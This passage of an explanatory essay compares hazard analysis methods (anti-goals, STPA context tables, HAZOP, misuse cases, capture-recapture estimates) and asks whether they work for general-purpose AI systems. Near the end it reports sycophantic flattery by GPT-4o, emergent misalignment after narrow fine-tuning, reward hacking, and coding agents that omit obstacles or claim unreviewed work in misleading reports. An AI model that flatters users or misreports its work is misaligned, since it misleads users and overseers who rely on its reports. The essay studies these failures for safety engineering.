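which means that a person p who has no authority to see a piece of information never knows it. For the calendar agent, "authorized" means being on the guest list. Negating the goal gives the anti-goal that somebody who is not on the guest list comes to know the details of the event.

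The analyst then asks three questions about the anti-goal. Asking who would benefit from it identifies possible attackers, such as a burglar or a curious colleague. Asking why they would want it identifies larger aims, such as learning when a house will be empty, and these may suggest other attacks. Asking how they could achieve it breaks the anti-goal into smaller steps, until each step is either something the attacker can do or a weakness in the software.

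Van Lamsweerde's main example is an online bank. A thief needs an account number and the matching PIN. The obvious attack is to try many PINs on one account, which banks prevent by allowing only a few attempts. But the relation between accounts and PINs works in both directions, so the formal derivation also produces the reverse attack, trying one PIN on many account numbers. A limit on PIN entries for each account doesn't stop this, because no account receives more than one attempt.

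The same reversal applies to the calendar agent. In the earlier misuse case, a colleague probed one user's week, and one possible defence was for the agent to ask the user's permission after the third request. Suppose instead that a manager knows a union meeting is at noon on Tuesday. He requests a separate meeting with every employee at that time and sees who has a clash. Each employee's agent receives only one request, so it never asks for permission.

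The bank example is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method finds unknown attacks, because other researchers had already reported the reverse attack when van Lamsweerde derived it. He had tried anti-goals on only four cases, while the method they extend had been used in more than 25 industrial projects. One of the four cases also shows a limit of the standard security patterns. For an online shop that used a separate payment company, the useful anti-goal, "the item is sent but not paid", came from negating an ordinary function of the shop and not from any of the patterns.

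An analyst can't use anti-goals to determine when an analysis is complete, because each countermeasure can become the target of a new anti-goal. Van Lamsweerde lists when this cycle ends as an open problem.

### Context tables

STPA's four types of unsafe control action don't specify the contexts in which a command is unsafe. John Thomas's context tables are a way to find them. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) explains what can happen when analysts have no such procedure. Fault trees trace an accident back to combinations of causes, but they come with no systematic way to find the causes and no rule for when to stop. Analysts often stop when the causes are no longer obvious, although the subtle ones may matter most. Thomas reproduces a published tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system that leaves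 out the possibility that the air traffic controller doesn't notice a warning. Another tree includes the possibility that air traffic control checks a difference in speed incorrectly, but not that it doesn't check at all. A HAZOP team would probably have caught that omission with the guide word NO.

To build a context table, the analyst chooses one command and uses the hazards to identify the variables that affect whether giving it is safe. The analyst then lists every combination of the variables' values and decides for each one whether giving the command would be hazardous, and whether it would be hazardous to give it too early or too late. A separate table covers the contexts in which withholding the command is hazardous.

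Thomas's example is the command to open a train's doors. The variables are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is lined up with a platform. Each has two values, which makes eight contexts. These fit into five rows, because the platform makes no difference while the train is moving or during an emergency. One row shows a conflict in the design. If there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors could kill passengers and so could keeping them shut. Thomas suggests solving this outside the door controller, by letting passengers escape to the next carriage and having the brakes stop the train.

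The same kind of table works for the calendar agent's command to send a notice after moving a meeting. Its variables come from two hazards defined earlier, H1 (details of an event reach somebody not invited to it) and H2 (the calendar shows a different time from the one the participants expect).

| Does the email mention another event? | Is the recipient invited to that other event? | Has the calendar accepted the change? | Result of sending the email |
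|---|---|---|---|
| No | Doesn't matter | Yes | Safe, unless it is late |
| No | Doesn't matter | No | H2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Safe, unless it is late |
| Yes | Yes | No | H2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | H1 |
| Yes | No | No | H1 and H2 |

The table covers all eight combinations but is still wrong, because its top row marks an email as safe even if it goes to a different Bob, who isn't invited to the moved meeting. In the HAZOP worksheet, pairing OTHER THAN with the recipient revealed this case. The context table has no variable for whether the recipient is invited to that meeting. Adding one fixes the problem and doubles the contexts to 16, but nothing in the original table would have shown the analyst that it was missing. Thomas accepts that the procedure still depends on the analyst to choose the right variables, but argues that every method requires this choice and that it is better to make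 it openly.

Even the four types of unsafe control action have changed. Early STPA studies covered commands that stop too soon but not commands that go on too long. Thomas's procedure revealed hazards that the shorter list had missed, and STPA has included "applied too long" since 2011.

Covering a whole model also takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 commands. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, giving 80 unsafe control actions, and each of those can have four kinds of loss scenario, giving 320 scenarios. At ten minutes each, the scenarios alone would take more than 50 hours.

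By Raeisdanaei and colleagues' own arithmetic, these numbers grow in proportion to the number of commands, with 16 scenarios for each, although they say the growth can be exponential. The number of contexts does grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 produce more than a million. There can also be more than 320 scenarios, since one unsafe control action can have several of the same kind. In the coding agent study, Carlucci and colleagues had 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 draft scenarios, or roughly 11 for each. A team facing numbers like these will be tempted to analyse fewer variables or to rush through the last hundred cells, and readers can't tell from the worksheet which cells were rushed.

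### Experiments that compare methods

Since nobody has a list of all the real hazards, researchers usually compare methods with one another. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports one of the more careful comparisons. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each combination of method and system went to one group, so a strong group or an easy system could not favour a single method throughout. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis, and each group then agreed on a common list of software safety requirements.

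| Method | Share of the requirements reported with all three methods | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA came first on both measures but took the longest. It still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figures in the left-hand column "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers that somebody finds. Here the denominator is everything the students reported with the three methods, so a hazard that every group missed doesn't lower any method's score. The three figures also add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if no two groups wrote down the same requirement or if the researchers combined the lists without removing duplicates. Either way, 44.3% is STPA's share of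 what the students reported, not the share of the real hazards that it found.

The measure of types may favour STPA a little, because the researchers sorted the requirements partly with a scheme of control flaws from one of Leveson's books. Although 21 people took part, the comparison of output is based on nine group lists, three for each method. The students said they had little experience of safety analysis, so the results are better evidence of how beginners do with each method than of how experts do.

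Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, conclude that the two methods deliver similar results. They studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. A second researcher, working from the same documents but without looking at the earlier results, used FMEA and found 21 failure modes. Severity was similar too, with 16 of the hazards rated catastrophic and 15 of the failure modes rated critical or catastrophic.

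This case study had only one analyst per method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. If the FMEA analyst was more experienced, for instance, he might have made up for a weaker method. Sulaman and colleagues also hypothesize that STPA helps analysts with limited experience find the "complete set of catastrophic hazards". Their evidence can't establish that, because two analysts who read the same documents could easily have missed the same catastrophe.

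Finding a hazard doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on it. The FMEA list included one deliberate attack, in which somebody impersonates a measuring device. The analyst gave it the highest score for severity but the lowest for likelihood, and it received the lowest risk priority number of the 21 entries.

Hazard counts can mislead when HAZOP is compared with another method, because the two methods may divide the same problems into different numbers of items. *Experience with STPA* (Hansen and Lundteigen, 2018) compared STPA with the results of earlier HAZOP workshops on one function of a system. It treated an unsafe control action as the equivalent of a HAZOP hazard, and found that four HAZOP hazards corresponded to nine unsafe control actions. Counting these items would have made STPA look more than twice as productive, even though both sets described the same problems. STPA also found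 many hazards that the HAZOP had missed. But the HAZOP found one that STPA had missed, which counts against Leveson's general claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do.

How well misuse cases do in experiments depends on the method they are compared with. In an experiment published in 2007, Stålhane and Sindre found that misuse case diagrams did better than FMEA tables at finding safety hazards. *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009) tested them against attack trees, which start from an attacker's aim and split it into the ways of achieving it. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Opdahl, Sindre and a colleague, 2014) moved the comparison from students to industry. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) summarises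 this research as showing that attack trees allowed better analysis than misuse cases. The finding deserves some extra weight because Sindre and Opdahl invented misuse cases and had no obvious reason to favour attack trees.

Ranking the methods by combining these results would be a mistake, because Stålhane and Sindre looked at accidents while Opdahl and Sindre looked at attacks, and a method can be good at finding one and poor at finding the other. None of the systems in the experiments described here in detail was a language model. The students could obtain documents describing what the train doors were supposed to do, but an analyst can't expect such documents for a chat assistant with no fixed function.

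### How far analysts disagree

If two competent teams used the same method on the same system and produced very different lists, neither list could be close to complete. The evidence on how much such lists differ is mostly indirect. In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment, only one group applied each method to each system, and Sulaman and colleagues had one analyst per method, so neither study can show how much results would differ between two users of the same method.

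In Guiochet's robot studies, one analyst could interpret 45% of the possible deviations and another only 6%. This suggests that the gap can be wide, although the analysts were working on different robots.

Carlucci and colleagues say that analysts using STPA are likely to differ over which losses matter, where the system ends, what counts as a controller and which loss scenarios are similar enough to group together. For example, an analyst who treats the calendar program as a controller will ask what happens when it shares an event automatically, which someone who treats it as a passive store of data may never consider. They regard such variation as normal for methods that rely on judgement, and say the methods are designed to open the judgements to inspection, not to remove them. They describe their own results as "one defensible application" of each method. That standard is reasonable for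 an exploratory study, but it gives a company little help in deciding whether one team's list is good enough to rely on.

Persuading analysts to agree wouldn't make their list of hazards complete. Thomas reviews research on experts who estimate how often people make mistakes, and reports that their estimates are usually overconfident and vary greatly between experts. Some techniques bring the estimates closer together, but critics point out that this doesn't make them more accurate. Likewise, two teams could agree on every hazard because they had the same training and overlooked the same things.

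### Estimating the missed hazards from two teams

When two lists of hazards differ, their overlap helps estimate how many hazards are missing from both. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count how many marked fish are in a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably took about half of the fish in the lake.

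Suppose two teams analyse the calendar agent without talking to each other. Team A finds 30 hazards, Team B finds 24, and 12 hazards appear on both lists. Team A found 12 of Team B's 24 hazards, or half of them. If Team B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, then Team A found about half of all the hazards too. Its 30 hazards are therefore half of the total, which must be about 60. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards and have m in common, the estimated total is

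N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards out of about 60, or about 70%, so about 18 remain unlisted.

The estimate is sensitive to how people match the entries. In the collision avoidance study, the researcher who compared the two lists missed one match, which a colleague found on review. If one match was also missed here, making the true overlap 13, the estimate would fall from 60 to about 55. It may also be unclear what counts as a match, since in Hansen and Lundteigen's count four entries on one list corresponded to nine on the other. Both teams should therefore use the same method, or at least rewrite their findings in the same form before comparing them.

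More seriously, the formula assumes that the teams' successes are independent, so that a hazard on Team A's list is no more likely than any other to be on Team B's. In practice, some hazards are much easier to think of than others. Suppose the agent has 100 hazards. Twenty are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 80 are obscure, and the chance is only 10%. On average, each team will find 26 hazards, 18 obvious and 8 obscure. The two lists will have about 17 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40 hazards in total. The teams have listed 35 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about five, when they had missed 65.

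The extreme case is a shared blind spot, a hazard that neither team could ever think of. Such a hazard has no effect on any number in the formula. Two teams that both regard a user's free hours as public knowledge will never list the colleague who probes the whole week, however many other hazards they find. Teams are likely to share blind spots if they trained on the same handbook, read the same design documents or worked from the same control structure. A large overlap between their lists may look reassuring when it mostly reflects what the teams have in common.

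The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks only for attackers and the other only for broken parts, their lists will hardly overlap. With three hazards in common instead of 12, the formula gives a total of 240, which is probably far too high. If the teams have the same task and similar training, the estimate is better read as a minimum. A company has good reason to keep looking if the estimate is 18 unlisted hazards, and even an estimate of zero would not be a good reason to stop. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the 18 could all be minor nuisances or could include a leaked diagnosis.

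## Whether hazards can be listed for a system with no fixed function

Two teams that analyse the calendar agent at least examine the same job. The chat assistant's job changes with every message, so one team might spend a month on medical questions and the other on computer code. Some researchers doubt that anyone can list the hazards of such a system.

### The argument in three premises

Their doubts combine into an argument with three premises:

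1. Each method starts from a finite description of what the designers want the system to do.
2. A general-purpose model has no such description at the level of detail where it fails.
3. Negating a function that nobody has described gives no definite hazard.

If all three are true, any list of hazards for a general-purpose model is incomplete, and nobody can tell by how much.

*ARGOS*, the paper on robots that take open-ended instructions, supports the first two premises. It criticises Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA), in which experts take a fixed list of a machine's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and write down the risks of each. A robot that accepts any instruction has "an effectively infinite functional space", and each task can also interact with whatever is in the room, which creates what the paper calls a "non-enumerable risk space". *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026),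 a survey of the same field, adds that embodied AI models may acquire abilities their designers didn't anticipate, and that users can adapt them further.

Doshi and colleagues think precise safety requirements are hard to state for general-purpose agents, and their privacy rule for the calendar agent shows why. The rule allows a notice to contain only an event's essential details, which they can define as its time, place, title and description. For an agent that writes any email a user asks for, "essential details" has no fixed meaning.

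Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, attributes the difficulty to the lack of an operational design domain. The term comes from self-driving cars, where the standard SAE J3016 defines it as the operating conditions in which a vehicle or driving feature is designed to work (University of York, *Defining the operating environment*). A car's domain might be motorways in clear weather, and evidence that it is safe there doesn't show that it is safe on city streets in snow. General-purpose models have no such defined conditions. Khlaaf argues that the number of possible applications, and so of risks, makes evaluating their safety "intractable". She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

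The argument depends on whether anybody can write rules that divide a chat assistant's answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An infinite number of possible behaviours isn't enough to prove it, because the calendar agent can also write an unlimited number of different emails, and a single rule about recipients covers them all.

### STPA starts from losses

Misuse cases and HAZOP both require a description of what the system is for, since misuse cases begin with use cases and HAZOP begins with a design intention. STPA appears not to require one, because its analysts begin with losses. A death is a loss whether the person was following a language model's advice about medicine, wiring or mushrooms.

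OpenAI took this approach in 2022, when Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, analysed Codex, a language model that wrote computer code. They defined four losses without first listing what the model was for:

- direct harm to people, property or the environment
- incitement, manipulation or radicalisation
- discrimination
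- errors of judgement with serious consequences

These are broad, but they exclude some things. For example, a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating doesn't count as a serious error.

Doshi and colleagues start with what each stakeholder values and invert each value to get a loss. This also works for the chat assistant. The parent who asks about paracetamol values the child's health, so one loss is that the child is injured.

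The difficulty comes in the next steps of STPA. For the parent's question, an analyst can write the hazard "the parent believes that a dose is safe when it is too high for the child" and invert it to get a testable constraint. For the assistant as a whole, the equivalent hazard would be "a user believes something false and dangerous", which is as vague as "the agent sends an unsafe email".

The control structure doesn't help much either. A user asks a question, the assistant answers, and the user acts on the answer somewhere the assistant can't observe. The assistant's only command is to give an answer, so whether that command is unsafe depends entirely on the context. A handful of yes-or-no variables described the context for the calendar agent's emails. The variables that matter for a child's dose of paracetamol, such as the child's weight and any other medicines, are irrelevant to a question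 about a tenancy agreement, which would need its own table.

With STPA, analysts can list losses without describing the system's functions, but they need such a description to identify specific hazards from those losses. Starting from losses is still worthwhile because it can draw attention to uses the company didn't plan for. For example, a team that has agreed to prevent injuries to children has a reason to examine medical questions, even if nobody at the company described the product as a medical adviser.

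### The Model Spec as a description of intended behaviour

AI companies publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, which seems to contradict premise 2. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution. OpenAI first released the Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly, including on 18 August 2026.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. Hard rules have the highest level, and neither users nor the companies building products on the model can override them. Most are prohibitions, and therefore negative requirements. One would apply, for example, if a user asked for help making a bomb. Defaults have less authority, and people can change them. For instance, the model should not normally be abusive, but it can write comic insults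 for a user who asks for them.

The Model Spec also gives examples of good and bad answers to difficult requests. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. In the good answer, the assistant helps with the plan, while in the bad one it insists that the user first justify the business ethically. OpenAI wants the rules to be clear enough that someone can take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking them. Where the rules are this clear, an analyst has a design intention to negate.

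The Model Spec already prohibited at least one well-known failure. *SpecEval* (2025) discusses an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI attributed this to changes in training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An analyst who had listed hazards by negating each rule in the Model Spec would have included sycophancy.

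However, OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a statement of intent, not a claim "that we can write down everything that matters". It compares the document to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs courts to interpret it. OpenAI does aim for a complete list of high-level policies, but a model can fail on details that those policies don't specify. For example, a policy that answers should be accurate applies to the question about paracetamol, but it doesn't mention the strength of the syrup.

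The description has grown through revisions. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It also added a section on supporting users' ties to the wider world, which discourages language that could make them isolated or emotionally reliant on the model. An analyst using the September version would have had no such section to negate. The August 2026 revision clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about its capabilities and limits. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, say that the document changes partly because OpenAI keeps finding new cases that need a rule.

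Khlaaf's work suggests a further objection, which would apply even if the intended behaviour were described perfectly. She argues that AI developers confuse safety with a system doing what they intended, whereas safety engineers also look for harm that the intended behaviour could cause. In the tobacco example, an analyst who only negated the Model Spec would list the moralising answer as a deviation, but would not list any deaths that followed if the good answer helped somebody sell more cigarettes. OpenAI can defend the good answer on grounds of intellectual freedom, and many people would agree. But the company would be accepting a risk, which an analyst who began with losses would at least record.

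Developers also can't assume that a model follows its description. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and partly because a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that companies should report how closely their models comply.

Premise 2 is too strong as a claim about general policies, because OpenAI has written such policies down in detail. It is much more plausible as a claim about the facts that make a particular answer dangerous.

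### Guide words as prompts

Many engineers would reject premise 3, which treats hazard analysis as a kind of deduction in which an analyst negates a function to get the hazard. Pumfrey saw guide words mainly as a way to start a discussion, and McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, likewise describe them as prompts. On this view, a team can find a hazard without a full description of the system. For example, someone might say "OTHER THAN" while the team is discussing medical answers, and a colleague might remember that children's paracetamol comes in more than one strength, so an answer could give the wrong dose.

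McDermid and colleagues propose prompts for analysts of general-purpose models, which they call "deviation classes". Each class is a general way for a model to go wrong, and the analyst works out what it would mean in a particular application. One class is distributional shift, where a model faces conditions that differ from its training data. Another is reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

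A self-driving car that crosses from France into Germany illustrates distributional shift. The analyst asks whether the road signs differ and whether signs that look the same mean the same thing. The analyst also checks the signs' size, because the car might detect a smaller sign too late.

The same classes can suggest hazards for the chat assistant. Suppose most web pages in its training data give doses in millilitres for the syrup sold in one country, and a parent elsewhere has a stronger syrup. The usual dose would then be an overdose. Reward hacking suggests another hazard. If people in training preferred reassuring answers, the assistant might tell a worried parent that the child will be fine when the child needs a doctor. Both hazards are specific enough to test, and they can be found without describing everything the assistant is for.

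The examples still rely on a description of one task. Without knowing that the parent wants a safe dose, the analyst couldn't say that the answer was wrong. McDermid and colleagues say that the idea of a deviation works for conventional systems because their tight scope makes it easier to say what the system is deviating from. They call the idea's extension to general-purpose models speculative.

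They also report that open-ended use makes hazard analysis harder even for products much simpler than language models. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, one to each front wheel plus one to the rear axle, or motors only at the back. Analysing the motor without knowing the arrangement meant considering all of them, which was harder than analysing one actual car.

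Prompts also give a team no way to know when to stop. A discussion of everything people might ask a chat assistant has no equivalent of the blank cells in a HAZOP worksheet, which show what is missing. The team may identify hazards well and still not know which subjects it never reached.

Premise 3 is therefore false as stated, because people can find definite hazards without a complete description. A weaker form of the conclusion still holds. Analysts can at least check a list of hazards for the calendar agent against a model of the agent, but they have no comparable model for the chat assistant as a whole. An incomplete list still helps analysts fix the hazards on it, but it is poor evidence that the assistant is safe.

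### Measuring capabilities first: Codex

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues tried to work around the problem by measuring what Codex could do before they looked for hazards, an order they acknowledge may seem counterintuitive. Risk assessors usually begin with some knowledge of a system's abilities, limits and ways of failing. Nobody yet had that knowledge for a language model that wrote code, so the measurements were meant to supply it.

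In tests with increasingly complex requests, Codex did well with programs that had two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It could write a single function or module but had trouble with programs that needed several modules. It also did poorly when parts of a program had to run at the same time. It could not handle a request such as the requirements for an aircraft.

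These results informed the risk ratings, which gave each hazard a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The number and letter together determined what the company should do. The table gives the decisions for catastrophic hazards.

| Probability | Rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | 1A, 1B or 1C | Stop operations and fix the problem immediately |
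| Remote | 1D | Upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
| Improbable | 1E | Acceptable with management review |

One hazard was that Codex might help people build weapons or other safety-critical systems that had previously required the resources of a state. The team rated it 1E because Codex could write code only for narrow, tightly specified tasks. The proposed controls included limits on how many requests a user could make. The team also recommended measuring Codex's abilities continuously while the product was in use.

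This rating could become outdated even if the hazard's severity and the model's users stayed the same. If a more capable model raised the hazard's likelihood from improbable to remote, the rating would become 1D and upper management would have to decide whether to accept it. At 1C, the next level up, the company would have to stop operations. The team wrote that the risk might increase as the model advanced.

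In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described as a step from generating code to "a general-purpose coding agent". The reason for the 1E rating no longer applies to such a model, so a company could not keep that rating without reassessing it. The change in the model doesn't by itself determine the new rating, because the probability also depends on the safeguards and on who has access.

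Measuring capabilities can replace a list of functions only while the capabilities are modest. If a model can't write a program with several modules, analysts can rule out every hazard that requires one, including hazards they haven't thought of. As the model improves, they can rule out fewer hazards, until they learn from the measurements only that it could do a great many things. They then need to know what people will use it for, which they didn't know at the start.

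A year later, Khlaaf criticised the Codex analysis, on which she had been lead author. She wrote that its "hazard sources", such as "application" and "system design", were too general to help analysts find hazards systematically. She also found it unclear how a company would apply the framework across many different uses.

### Combining attributes: ARGOS

ARGOS deals with open-ended instructions by describing the world instead of the robot's functions. Nobody can list every instruction, but many of them involve the same kinds of people, objects and tasks. The method works in four steps, shown here with a robot that has to deliver hot soup while a child is playing:

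1. Software picks out the important elements of the instruction, such as "child" and "delivery".
2. It looks up each element in a set of rules written by experts. The entry for a child includes being able to dart sideways quickly, and the entry for a delivery includes precise timing when the robot releases the object.
3. A language model combines up to three of these risk factors into a hazard scenario. In this case the child runs in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child.
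4. The model turns the scenario into a safety requirement, using a standard for personal care robots and the robot's own specifications. Here the requirement is that a robot carrying something hot must limit how sharply it brakes.

The scenario is a good one because a safety feature causes harm. An analyst who considered collisions and spills separately might have recommended the emergency stop.

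*ARGOS* expanded 48 initial scenarios into 365. It compared its method with two simpler ones that used the same language model: a plain prompt, and a prompt to reason step by step about what could physically happen. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored the scenarios from 1 to 10. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems also scored a sample of 108, without knowing which method had produced each one. The table gives the average scores on that sample for uncovering rare or hidden risks.

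| Method | Gemini-3-Pro | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 6.66 | 5.29 |
| Combining attributes | 8.56 | 7.26 |

The human reviewers and Gemini-3-Pro both preferred combining attributes, but they disagreed about the step-by-step prompt. The human reviewers found its scenarios repetitive. In one case about delivering hot water, it described a slipping risk six times, and the reviewers labelled such output "correct nonsense". Since Gemini-3-Pro was less sensitive to repetition, the human scores are better evidence. They show an advantage of about 0.8 points for combining attributes over the plain prompt, which is smaller than the advantage in Gemini-3-Pro's scores, and scores for individual scenarios varied widely.

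None of these figures measures coverage. The evaluation does include a "physical risk coverage" score, on which the full method averaged 7.81 out of 10 and a plain prompt 6.96. But a language model produced this score by making its own list of the risks in a scenario and checking whether the requirements dealt with them. A hazard missing from both the requirements and the model's list would not lower the score.

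The prompts also forbid the language model to introduce any object, event or condition that the starting scenario doesn't mention, so a dog can't run into the kitchen unless the scenario includes a dog. This keeps the results relevant and physically plausible, but it excludes many of the surprises that make homes hard to analyse.

The method still depends on a finite description, but experts can reuse it when the instructions change. They can also use it to see how many combinations remain. The paper's 22 example risk factors could form 231 pairs and 1,540 groups of three, although a given instruction would involve only a few of them.

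A similar approach might work for parts of the chat assistant's job. An analyst could combine an exhausted parent, a cold remedy that contains paracetamol and a question about doses, and identify the hazard of the child receiving the drug twice. The experts behind ARGOS could rely on physics to connect a sudden stop with spilled soup, but no equally reliable rules predict how a grieving user will take a joke. Someone would also have to write entries for every subject people ask about, from tenancy agreements to limericks.

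### What a narrower deployment buys and costs

Khlaaf thinks engineers can assess a general-purpose model without first solving the general problem. She recommends a separate assessment for each intended use, starting with a stated operational design domain. Her version of this domain covers the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake. Analysts then consider how these interact. In one of her examples, the training data for a program that detects skin cancer may not represent darker skin properly, so the program may miss a patient's tumour.

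Suppose a company turns the chat assistant into a service that answers questions about children's non-prescription medicines in one country. The design intention for the paracetamol question now applies, with small changes, to most of what the service does. MORE and LESS have a clear meaning again because the important part of each answer is a dose. A team can also list the medicines on sale and check each one.

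Following the University of York guidance for self-driving cars, the developers would then have to show that the system is safe within its domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. For the medicines service, the safe state could be a referral to a pharmacist. If the developers can't show that the service is safe within its domain, they may have to narrow the domain further, perhaps to paracetamol alone.

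The edge of the domain is harder to detect when it depends on what a user says than when it depends on the weather. A car can measure rain, but the service can find out about a child's liver disease only from the parent, who may not mention it. The service could ask about illnesses before giving any dose, but that would make the conversation longer, and some parents will abandon it.

The most obvious drawback of narrowing is that the service does less. A parent who asks about a prescription drug at three in the morning gets a referral to a pharmacy that may be closed, while the general assistant might have given a correct answer. Doshi and colleagues are willing to give up some autonomy and usefulness in return for stronger guarantees. They also think that some high-stakes settings may call for no agent at all.

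Analysts also have to repeat this work for each product. Khlaaf's list of applications has 17 broad areas, including law, human health and finance, and an analyst would have to divide each one further before writing a design intention. McDermid and colleagues warn that safety engineers do most of their work by hand, and consider this unworkable given the number of applications and how quickly they change.

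Stating a narrower function is not enough either, because the model keeps its other abilities. One hazard that Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues listed was that people might use Codex as a general language model instead of for writing code. They suggested treating output without any code as a sign of misuse. The medicines service has no such simple test, because harmful and helpful answers about medicine can look much alike.

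Finally, separate analyses of narrow products can miss a hazard that the products share. If many products use the same model, a flaw in it could affect them all at once. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at the same time. A shipping regulator has no authority over trains or airlines, so they suggest that national AI regulators look for such risks.

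## Whether the methods would have found failures that occurred

Another way to judge the methods is to apply them to past failures. If a method produces no entry for a failure that occurred, its lists have a gap that checking for blank cells would not reveal. Four failures from 2025 and 2026 are useful for this because there is some record of both what the system did and what its developers wanted it to do.

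### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

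The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the new training signal from users' ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

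OpenAI had stated the intended function in the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. It also said, but only after the complaints, that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the update was meant to make that personality more intuitive and effective.

### Wide effects of narrow training

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave worse on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write code with security holes might start giving harmful advice about money.

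Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but varies from one test question to another. They tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could help predict how well it would behave on them afterwards. This early warning comes from measuring the model, which none of the three methods involves.

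Researchers produce emergent misalignment on purpose, so there is no product description. The closest thing to an intended function is the training task, such as "write code like these examples". That task doesn't define how the model should behave in any other conversation.

### Obstacles missing from reports

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of two new models, Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays its finding that both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting their work. The New Stack, a technology news site, described the increase for Astra as a doubling, but Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, points out that the site's headline gives no baseline.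 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

Other tests suggest that the problem is common among coding agents. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. So more than half of all runs ended in a misleading report. In these runs, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they looked at every file.

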